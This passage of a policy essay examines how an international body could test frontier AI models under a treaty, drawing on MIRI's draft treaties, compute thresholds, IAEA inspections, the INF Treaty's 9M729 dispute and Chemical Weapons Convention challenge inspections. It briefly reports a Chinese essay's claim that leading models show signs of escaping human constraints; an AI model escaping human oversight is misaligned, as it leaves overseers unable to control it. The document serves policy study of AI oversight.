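The rules on testing are almost the same in both. Under Article XIII of the September draft, officials test models at the agency's own facilities or in data centres it monitors, using methods the agency chooses. A party gets no access to a model it didn't train unless the owner agrees. China would never handle Alder, but it might receive a summary of the results.

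The November draft lets the technical body ask for copies of a model, including the finished one, and requires the body to pass everything it "receives or generates" to the United States and China without filtering. Read literally, this could send an American developer's weights to China. The draft's testing article suggests otherwise, so negotiators would have to specify which rule prevails.

Requiring both powers to agree also has uneven effects. If either inspector refuses to approve a training run, the run can't start, so disagreement favours caution. But the United States could block an inspection of an American site that China found suspicious. Although this is less serious because each country's intelligence services would still be watching the other, China would have to do without international inspectors when it needed them most.

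### Why computation decides coverage

Both drafts sort training runs by the amount of computation, before the run starts. *Article IV* of the September draft bans runs above 10^24 operations. Developers may carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under the agency's supervision, and smaller ones without telling anyone. A model with 10 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of training data would take

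6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 operations

so its developer would have to report it first. Larch, the hypothetical model just under the European threshold, would be almost ten times over the limit for a ban.

The agency uses its tests to help judge whether the thresholds are still in the right place, not to decide whether a particular model is covered. It can also order a pause if it sees worrying abilities during a supervised run, but the treaty already covers that run because of its size.

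Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits based on what a model can do, but they chose limits based on computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing the model after training would be too late for a treaty meant to stop dangerous models from existing. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as how they trained new ones, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

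They also argue that a number leaves less room for dispute than a description in words. As a precedent, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But the two countries still quarrelled over the measurements. In the 1980s the American government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, while scientists disagreed about how to convert earthquake readings into explosive power. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after both countries agreed to allow measurements at their test sites. AI inspectors would likewise have to rely on estimates for a hidden training run.

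To make hidden runs harder, both drafts require parties to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At full speed they would reach 10^22 operations, the threshold for reporting, in about a week, so a developer could evade the reporting rule fairly easily. Reaching 10^24, the threshold for the ban, would take about two years.

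### What the computation rule costs

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If a model needs 10^24 operations today, an equally capable one will need 10^24 / 3^t after t years. It will fall below the reporting threshold of 10^22 when

3^t = 100, so t ≈ 4.2 years

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) later estimated a sixfold fall each year, which would shorten this to about 2.6 years. The agency would then miss the model, because it tests only models from training runs that developers have declared.

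Both drafts try to prevent this by banning research into better training methods and by letting the director-general lower the thresholds quickly. The research ban would be hard to enforce because, as Scher and colleagues accept, a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention. A single discovery can also have a large effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself.

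The rule would also cover many models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations as of mid-2025. The treaty couldn't recall models whose weights were already public, so it would only limit their further training. Both drafts allow exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

MIRI can accept these errors because it thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, which would be far worse than banning a harmless model. Governments that wanted to regulate powerful models and keep using them would be less willing to cover so many models by mistake. They could keep the computation threshold for early reporting, as the EU does, and use the agency's test of the finished model to decide whether the heavier duties apply.

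In that case the November draft's voting rule would have to change. If a finding that Alder is covered needed both countries' agreement, the United States could keep Alder out of the treaty by withholding its vote. The testers' finding should instead stand unless both countries reject it.

### What nuclear inspectors may demand

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model for an international AI inspectorate. It checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't using civilian nuclear material to make them. Scher and colleagues say it monitors over 700 declared facilities.

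IAEA inspectors get their powers mainly from an agreement between the agency and each country. The country declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors can then read its records, measure and sample the material, and install cameras and seals. On routine visits they may go only to agreed points within the declared facilities. If the IAEA finds the country's information inadequate, it can seek a "special inspection" of other places, but it has to consult the country and get its agreement. If the country refuses, the IAEA's board of 35 states, none of which has a veto, can decide that access is essential and urgent. The country then has a legal duty to provide it.

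Since 1997 many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which opens more places to inspectors, usually at 24 hours' notice. Countries can still reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced ones. MIRI's drafts have a similar weakness, because the inspected country must approve the members of a short-notice inspection team.

An AI testing body would do most of its work in the United States and China, where the IAEA has the least authority. Both are among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all five accept IAEA inspections only at civilian facilities they volunteer. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent than the IAEA, since its inspectors have watched the United States and Russia destroy their stockpiles.

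### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, which can be used in bombs, in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and laboratory analysis pointed to several operations over about three years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to contain undeclared nuclear waste, and samples from those sites could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made.

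On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, claiming they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. The IAEA's board studied the photographs and, on 25 February, gave the country a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the treaty.

The board reported the case to the UN Security Council, which asked North Korea in May to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. The deal postponed the inspection for years, and it never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

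The inspectors needed only small samples from places North Korea had let them visit to detect that its declaration was deliberately false. But they had no way to enter places it kept closed, and only the Security Council could apply pressure. North Korea was a poor country with few allies. The United States or China would have less to fear if it refused an AI test, because each could veto any action by the Security Council.

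North Korea also accused the IAEA of taking sides by relying on American intelligence. The photographs were good evidence, but an AI treaty would face the same accusation, because both of MIRI's drafts depend heavily on what national intelligence services choose to share.

Treating an untested model as covered by the treaty would remove the advantage of refusing a test, as it would under reciprocal testing, but it wouldn't give inspectors access to the data centre.

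### Stolen weights and scarce testers

Developers would worry that spies could steal their models from the testing body, which would be an especially attractive target if it kept the best models of several countries in one building. Even a large model fits on a pocket-sized drive. The theft would also be harder to detect than a theft of plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

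The body can reduce this risk by not collecting the models. Both drafts let officials test in monitored data centres, and the November draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site. The methods for protecting weights in reciprocal tests would work for international testers too. But both drafts let the body demand copies of models. A treaty on commercial models should drop that power, or require the copies to stay on machines at the developer's site.

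Finding the testers could be harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so 200 testers of similar skill would be equivalent to 4% of them. The companies can pay several times a UN salary. The British institute's success in hiring suggests that some good people will accept less money for work they consider important. A treaty could also let the body set its own pay scale or borrow staff from national institutes.

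Borrowed staff still depend on their governments for their careers, which can make an inspection body less independent. The UN commission that inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War relied heavily on experts lent by member states. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying. In December 1999, the UN replaced the commission with one whose staff were UN employees.

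An AI testing body could likewise employ its staff directly and bar American and Chinese staff from testing models from each other's countries. That would shrink the pool of experts further, because so many come from those two countries. Long contracts would help keep testers impartial, since a tester who expects to need a job at an AI company in two years has a reason not to offend AI companies.

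### Slow decisions and powerful members

International organisations take a long time to set up. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a nuclear agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in July 1957. An AI body that took as long would start work on models several generations newer than those its founders had in mind. Scher and colleagues propose building up in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and confidence. The existing network of national institutes could provide the first staff and test methods while governments negotiated the rest.

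Once the body existed, it could act quickly. The September draft gives the council 24 hours to look for consensus on a threshold change before it votes. Both drafts give a country 24 hours to open a suspected site after an inspection is called. These deadlines would be useful only if the body had enough testers to meet them.

Powerful members could also use the body to serve their own interests. The November draft explicitly gives them control. The September draft gives them no veto, but it bases contributions on the UN's scale, under which the United States pays 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. Unless the council capped their shares, either country could cripple the agency by withholding its contribution.

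The one advantage of the November arrangement is that neither country could take over the technical body without the other noticing. It offers little to other parties. As under reciprocal testing, they could not order a test of the two powers' military models. A compromise would let the two powers veto changes to the threshold but not findings on particular models. The testers would not need the powers' permission to apply the threshold.

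### Countries outside the treaty

An international body has no authority over countries that haven't joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. MIRI's drafts deal with this by denying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. That could work against most countries, because only a few companies can make the chips. It would be a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

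As a last resort, both drafts allow members to sabotage or bomb facilities if they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits automatically counts as such an attempt, so a mistaken finding that a run had exceeded 10^24 operations could help to justify an attack. Both drafts require the force to be necessary and proportionate, but the council reviews the attack afterwards and does not have to approve it beforehand. An independent check of the finding should therefore come before any attack.

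Inspectors can sometimes work in places that haven't joined a treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and China would object to its joining as a state.

### The proposals of 2026

Several governments called for international oversight of AI in the autumn of 2026, but none of the main proposals so far would give anyone the power to test a model.

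The most relevant proposal is in a statement that Norway and Finland led at the United Nations in September. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the European Commission's president. They want companies to test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement leaves open who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold.

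The statement remains open to other leaders, and the number of signatory countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed by then.

Four days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Balakrishnan also saw a possible need for an institution to set common technical standards, and gave the IAEA as an example. A framework convention usually sets out general principles and leaves the binding details for later, so it might take many years to give a body the power to test models. Countries adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, and its first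 binding emission targets took effect in 2005. Balakrishnan also wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, which would be hard to reconcile with a council of two.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", ways to shut systems down, and shared alerts about serious incidents. It has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The words "where appropriate" leave each company to decide when outsiders may test its models. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the signatories' view that no state, company or international organisation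 can manage all the risks alone. That is a reasonable case for cooperation, but it leaves open who decides when they disagree.

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

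A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The announcement by the UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists independent checks among its subjects, along with human oversight and disclosure of risks. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage over the September statement. But it has no permanent staff to run tests, and its declarations aren't legally binding. Britain and Norway have also agreed, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to look for ways to make their international efforts support each other, but that statement creates no legal obligations either.

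### Where the United States and China stand

The American government has been hostile to an international regulator. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Trump has since become more willing to talk about the risks, but on 19 November 2026 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). An international body that could demand Alder's weights would go well beyond what he has opposed.

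China has been friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. But the Chinese government doesn't appear to have offered to let an international organisation's staff into Chinese data centres, which would be much harder than supporting the organisation.

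Other countries could set up a testing body without the United States and China. It could examine open-weight Chinese models immediately, and closed American models if their developers volunteered them, as OpenAI and Anthropic might after signing the Paris Call. Its members would get better evidence than most of them could produce alone. But if the developer of a closed model refused, the body would be no better able to examine it than any foreign government.

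## The 9M729 missile: a dispute over whether a weapon was covered

No two states have yet disputed whether a treaty covers an AI model, but between 2013 and 2019 the United States and Russia had a very similar dispute over whether the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. By the end, both governments accepted that the missile existed and that Russia launched it from the ground, but they disagreed about how far it could fly. The treaty collapsed before anyone settled the question.

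### How the treaty defined range

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

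The negotiators listed the existing missiles by name, but they needed a rule for new ones. Article VII (Reagan Library, 1987) defines range differently for the two main kinds of missile. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts along a predictable arc, and its range is the distance of its longest test flight. A cruise missile flies like an aircraft, and its range is "the maximum distance which can be covered by the missile" when it is "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion". That distance is measured along the ground beneath the flight path, from launch to impact.

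The ballistic rule relies on the owner's tests, so it is easy to apply but also to exploit. In May 2012 Russia flew a new ballistic missile, the RS-26, about 5,800 km, then only 2,050 km in two later tests. The long flight put the RS-26 above the treaty's upper limit, so Russia could call it an intercontinental missile that the treaty didn't cover. Some analysts thought Russia wanted it for closer targets, but the United States never declared the RS-26 a violation.

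The cruise missile rule depends on what the missile could do, whatever its owner has tested. This closes the loophole, but it makes range hard to establish from outside. A cruise missile can turn in flight or come down early, and its fuel use varies with altitude and route. The Congressional Research Service concludes that observers probably couldn't estimate the maximum range from a single flight. The owner can also put in less fuel. If a missile can fly 2,500 km on a full tank and burns fuel at a steady rate, a 480 km flight needs only

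480 / 2,500 ≈ 19%

of the fuel.

Article VII also contains an exception for testing. Countries sometimes test naval missiles on land because doing so is cheaper and makes data easier to collect. A cruise missile didn't count as ground-launched if its owner fired it from a fixed launcher used only for tests and didn't intend to base it on land.

### The accusation and the commission

American intelligence noticed Russian cruise missile tests at the Kapustin Yar site in western Russia in 2008, but took years to work out what kind of missile Russia was testing. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that it could have been a ship- or air-launched missile, which the treaty allowed.

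The US government raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and made it public in July 2014. In a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014), the State Department accused Russia of breaking its promise not to "possess, produce, or flight-test" a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. The report didn't name the missile or describe the evidence.

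Russia denied the charge and complained about the lack of detail. The State Department responded in its 2017 report that it had given Russia the coordinates of the tests, the designation of the launcher's chassis and the names of the companies involved. Outside experts did not see this information, and many suspected a different cruise missile, the R-500, until American officials ruled it out. The United States made the name 9M729 public only in November 2017. A year later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov still complained that the United States had provided no objective data. He insisted that it had to identify the missile and the specific test launches before any serious inquiry could begin, according to The Herald's *US provides no objective data on Russia’s alleged breach of INF Treaty*.

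The treaty had a body for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission. Under Article XIII, either country could call a meeting and the other had to attend. The article provided no vote or outside judge, so the two countries could resolve a dispute only by agreement.

The United States called a meeting of the commission for November 2016, over two years after the public accusation. The commission had not met for more than a decade. Delegations from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine talked in Geneva for two days. Russia reportedly began deploying the missile the following month. At a second meeting in December 2017, Russia could no longer deny that the missile existed, but it reportedly denied having tested it beyond 500 km. The two meetings made no progress, according to Topychkanov, Kile and Davis in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*.

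### The American account of the tests

On 30 November 2018, Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how he believed Russia had disguised the missile's range. His office published the full statement as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*.

According to Coats, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well beyond 500 km, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km, which the treaty allowed for short-range land-based missiles. Each set of tests could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. Russia was also developing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it had expected that work to disguise the 9M729's development.

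The accusation depends on both sets of tests having used the same missile. If Russia had fired a naval missile from the fixed launcher and a different, shorter-range one from the vehicle, the tests would not have violated the treaty. Coats said the United States had given Russia detailed information about the long flights, but he didn't explain in his statement how analysts concluded that the missiles were the same.

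Coats also accused Russia of asking for more information in order to learn how the United States had detected the violation. Those details could have helped Russia hide its next tests better, but it would also have needed them to answer the charge if it was innocent.

### Russia's account and the display

Four days before the date on Coats's statement, Ryabkov presented the Russian case. He described the 9M729 as an upgrade of a missile that Russia already used with its Iskander-M launcher. He said that when Russia fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017, it flew less than 480 km. American officials had once suggested that the missile flew with a partly filled tank. Ryabkov replied that Russia had explained features of the fuel system that made this impossible.

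At talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to show the missile to the Americans. In return, it wanted the United States to demonstrate that its Mk 41 launchers in Romania, part of a missile defence system, couldn't fire banned cruise missiles. The American negotiator, Andrea Thompson, complained that Russia was refusing a proper inspection, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Rejects Russian Offer to Save INF Missile Treaty* (2019). She argued that looking at the missile would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel", and demanded that Russia destroy it under verification.

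Russia went ahead with a display on 23 January at a military theme park near Moscow. *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, reports that foreign military attachés and journalists saw the missile's container and an Iskander-M launcher armed with four 9M729s. Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky told them that a more powerful warhead and a new control system had made the missile longer and heavier. He claimed that the extra weight had cut its range by 10 km, to 480 km. A diagram showed a fuel tank and engine almost identical to those of the older missile.

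American officials stayed away, calling the event a publicity exercise and arguing that a static display couldn't show how far the missile could fly. They were right about the display, since visitors could not measure the fuel tank or check that the missiles on show were the same as those Russia had tested. But the United States was asking Russia to destroy the missile, not to submit it to a better test, and Russia could hardly do that without admitting the violation it denied.

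| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| What the 9M729 is | A new missile, developed secretly since about the mid-2000s | An upgrade of an existing Iskander-M missile |
| How far it can fly | Between 500 and 5,500 km | 480 km |
| Whether it flew beyond 500 km in tests | Yes, from a fixed launcher | Never |
| How to resolve the dispute | Russia destroys the missiles and launchers under verification | Both countries show the equipment in dispute |

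The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. In a statement that day, the United States blamed Russia alone (reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019)). Russia's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of using misleading information to escape the treaty's limits, and called the deployment of Mk 41 launchers "a grave violation" (The Pioneer's *Russian Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the United States* (2019)).

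The Mk 41 dispute was also about what a piece of equipment could do. Each government was asking the other to prove that its equipment lacked a capability.

### Why nobody could settle the dispute

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) warns that it may be hard to prove, with evidence that every party trusts, that a condition for relaxing limits on AI has been met, even if the condition is clearly defined. In the 9M729 dispute, the 500 km limit was clear, but the United States and Russia had no shared evidence about the missile's range.

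The treaty allowed inspections for only 13 years. Each country could make up to 20 routine inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspections ended in May 2001, about seven years before the suspicious tests began. Continued inspections might have revealed the missile earlier, but they probably would not have settled the dispute over its range, because routine inspectors counted missiles and launchers at listed sites and had no right to watch test flights. Counting was also the main job of New START's inspectors.

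The United States therefore relied on its own intelligence, which it could not publish without exposing its methods. Countries that hadn't seen the intelligence had to choose which government to believe. Even US allies took time to accept the finding in full. In October 2018 NATO said only that a Russian violation was "the most plausible assessment". The Netherlands announced in November that it had independent confirmation. On 4 December, more than four years after the United States publicly accused Russia, NATO's foreign ministers stated without qualification in their *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) that the missile violated the treaty.

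No neutral party had the right to examine the missile, and the commission could not appoint one unless both countries agreed. Article XV let either country withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and nobody had to approve its reasons. The United States could therefore withdraw on the basis of its own finding, but it could not get a ruling that bound Russia.

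Better evidence might not have saved the treaty. In 2007 Russia's defence minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave so that it could deploy the banned missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. When President Trump announced the American withdrawal in October 2018, he cited China's missiles as well as Russia's violation. Topychkanov and colleagues thought both countries seemed inclined to let the treaty collapse. A neutral test would at least have made it harder for the country in the wrong to blame the other.

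The strongest public evidence came six years after the treaty ended. In October 2025 a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that a 9M729 fired at Ukraine on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 km, according to The Star's *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). That is two and a half times the range Russia had declared. Ukraine had counted 23 launches since August, and analysts reviewed images of debris marked 9M729, according to The Moscow Times (2025). The report strongly supports the American account, although the distance was reported by a source in a country at war with Russia, and Russia could have modified the missile after 2019.

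### Lessons for AI models

An AI treaty would also need a definition of ability that testers can apply. If it used a model's best recorded score, like the rule for ballistic missiles, developers would have a reason to avoid demanding tests. A rule based on what the model could do is better, but the treaty would have to specify the test conditions. "Standard design mode" would be too vague for a model, because the software setup alone can change its score, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Increasing the computing budget until the results stopped improving would be the equivalent of flying a missile until its fuel runs out.

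A developer could also divide its tests in the way Coats described. The developer of Alder, the hypothetical American model, might let it attack a whole company network with a budget of $20 a run, and give it a large budget only for attacks on single software flaws. Alder would fail the first tests, and the second would show skills that fall short of a full break-in. Even if both reports were accurate, an objecting state would need the right to request the missing test, an attack on the whole network with a large budget.

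If a treaty exempted models built for research, a developer could exploit the exemption in a similar way, by testing a dangerous model as a research model and later using it for something else. The exemption should end when the use changes, and the earlier test records should count when deciding whether the treaty covers the model.

A demonstration for foreign diplomats in which Alder failed would prove about as little as Russia's display, because the developer would have chosen the tasks, settings and model version.

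But an AI test is far easier to repeat than a missile test. Each flight uses up a cruise missile and needs hundreds of kilometres of cleared space. Testers can copy a model, run it a hundred times, change one setting and run it again. Each run can be cheap, as in the British institute's network test. A digital fingerprint can also confirm that both sides are discussing the same model, whereas visitors to Russia's display had no way to check that they were looking at the disputed missile.

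AI is harder in other ways. An engineer who could measure a missile's fuel, weight and engine could calculate roughly how far it would fly, but nobody can work out the limit of a model's abilities by inspecting its weights. Missile flights are also hard to hide from foreign sensors, while a developer can test a model inside a data centre without producing anything a satellite could recognise. A state that objected to a closed model might therefore start with much weaker evidence than the United States had in 2014.

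## Settling disputes over a foreign AI model

The United States and Russia never settled the 9M729 dispute, partly because neither could order a test that the other had to accept. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, can order such a test of another member. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the convention's 193 members. The convention's dispute rules are meant for states suspected of breaking the ban, but an AI treaty could use much the same procedure to decide whether the treaty covers a model.

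### Requests for clarification

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state with doubts about another member can ask it for an explanation. The other state has ten days to reply with enough information to answer the doubt. The doubting state can also send its request through the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours. The same ten-day deadline then applies. If the reply is inadequate, the council can call for a group of experts to examine the available data and report the facts. If the doubt is not resolved within 60 days, the doubting state can ask for a special session of all the members.

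At this stage, the council and the full membership can recommend a solution but not impose one, and the other state can keep giving the same answer. The deadlines at least expose evasion early. Article IX also lets a state ask about a situation that is merely "ambiguous", so under a similar AI treaty, China would not have to accuse the United States of cheating to ask why it had left a model out.

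### Challenge inspections

A state can also skip these steps and request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse. The council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members (31) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the host can take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, the inspection goes ahead if nine of the other 39 members abstain.

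MIRI's September 2025 draft has the opposite rule, requiring a majority of its council to vote for an inspection. A state with few allies could get an inspection under the chemical weapons rule but probably not under MIRI's.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can dispute the boundaries of the site, but it has to bring them there within 36 hours. They can then argue about the boundaries for another 72 hours, after which the host's version stands. The host must let them into the area they asked for within

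36 + 72 = 108 hours

of their arrival in the country. While they wait, the inspectors watch the exits and can check vehicles leaving the site, apart from private cars.

A government would struggle to empty a chemical plant in four and a half days with inspectors at the gate, but a developer could replace or delete a model in minutes without moving anything past them. An AI treaty would therefore need an order that took effect as soon as the request arrived and required the developer to publish the model's digital fingerprint and preserve every version and test log.

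No inspector may come from the requesting state or the host state. The requesting state can propose an observer, and if the host turns the observer away, the inspectors must record this in their report. They also report the facts and how well the host cooperated. The governments on the council then decide whether the host has broken the convention, normally by a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes.

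### Managed access

The convention lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, under rules known as managed access. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to testing for banned chemicals or related substances. It can also have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a sensitive area.

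In return, a host can't use secrecy to hide a violation, and if it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. It might lift part of a cover, or let them look into a room from the doorway.

Under the same rule, the developer of Alder, the hypothetical closed American model, could withhold transcripts of the model's reasoning but would have to offer a substitute, such as a few simple counts or a supervised reading of a sample.

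The host and the inspectors may interpret "every reasonable effort" differently, and if they can't agree, the inspectors can only report that the host did too little. An AI treaty could list acceptable substitutes in advance, so that a developer couldn't spend weeks negotiating over each one.

### A procedure no state has used

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none appears to have done so since. The OPCW still trains inspectors for one. At the time of the update, however, 20 members had given it no usable information about visas for inspectors, and 51 had not named the airport or other entry point a team should use. These gaps could delay an inspection that is supposed to start within hours.

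The OPCW's staff can't open an investigation on their own, as its director-general reminded the council in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025). States with suspicions have acted in other ways. Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 Russian breaches of the convention since 2022 and asked the OPCW to help identify those responsible, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2025). The United States concluded on its own in April 2025 that Sudan had used chemical weapons, and imposed sanctions that June, as reported in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. Sudan responded by setting up a national committee to investigate.

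In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria after a chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

States probably avoid challenge inspections because requesting one means publicly accusing another state. A request can also expose the intelligence behind the suspicion, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent. The right to inspect may still have deterred some cheating, but the record can't show how much. An AI treaty could make requests less hostile by retesting a few models near the threshold every year, some chosen by lot and some by other states.

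The OPCW is also short of money. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that it was missing about €21 million of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The OPCW's head planned to pause operations in December. An AI testing body could keep money for disputed tests in a separate fund, paid in advance, so that it could still meet its deadlines for a while if a large member stopped paying.

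### Experts, arbitrators and judges

The states could instead give the decision to people who don't represent governments. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, gave a technical question to such people in its first case. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Albania denied knowing about the mines, and Britain couldn't prove who had laid them.

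The court appointed three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, and sent them to the Albanian coast. They checked what lookouts there could see and hear at night, and concluded that lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. In April 1949 the judges found that Albania must have known about the minelaying and was responsible for the damage. The officers had answered a narrow factual question, and the judges decided its legal consequences.

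The court also said that when a state has exclusive control of its territory, the injured state may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. A closed model is under its home state's control in much the same way. But when Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, the court drew no conclusion against it from that refusal alone. Albania didn't settle the compensation until the 1990s.

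A panel set up for the treaty could know more about AI than the ICJ's judges, but its members would have to be independent. In a dispute over hormone-treated beef, appeal judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) threw out the main findings of a panel in 2008 because two of the panel's scientific advisers had worked on the international safety assessments at issue. Many people qualified to judge an AI test have worked for a developer or a national institute, so the states should agree on a list of acceptable experts before any dispute.

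Finke points out that states might reject an expert council's view of AI's risks because they weigh those risks differently or are more cautious than the council. They would have less reason to reject an answer to a narrower question, such as how often Alder breaks into a particular network under stated conditions.

In arbitration, the parties submit a dispute to a tribunal set up for the case, which can issue a binding ruling even if one state stays away. In 2013, the Philippines brought a case against China over the South China Sea, using a compulsory procedure in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. The tribunal had to decide whether certain islands could support human habitation or economic life, because that determined how much sea a state could claim around them. China refused to take part, so the tribunal relied partly on historical records of people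 who had lived there. It ruled largely for the Philippines in 2016, and China rejected the ruling.

| Procedure | How it starts | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification under Article IX | One state asks; the other must answer in ten days | Nobody; the council and the members can only recommend |
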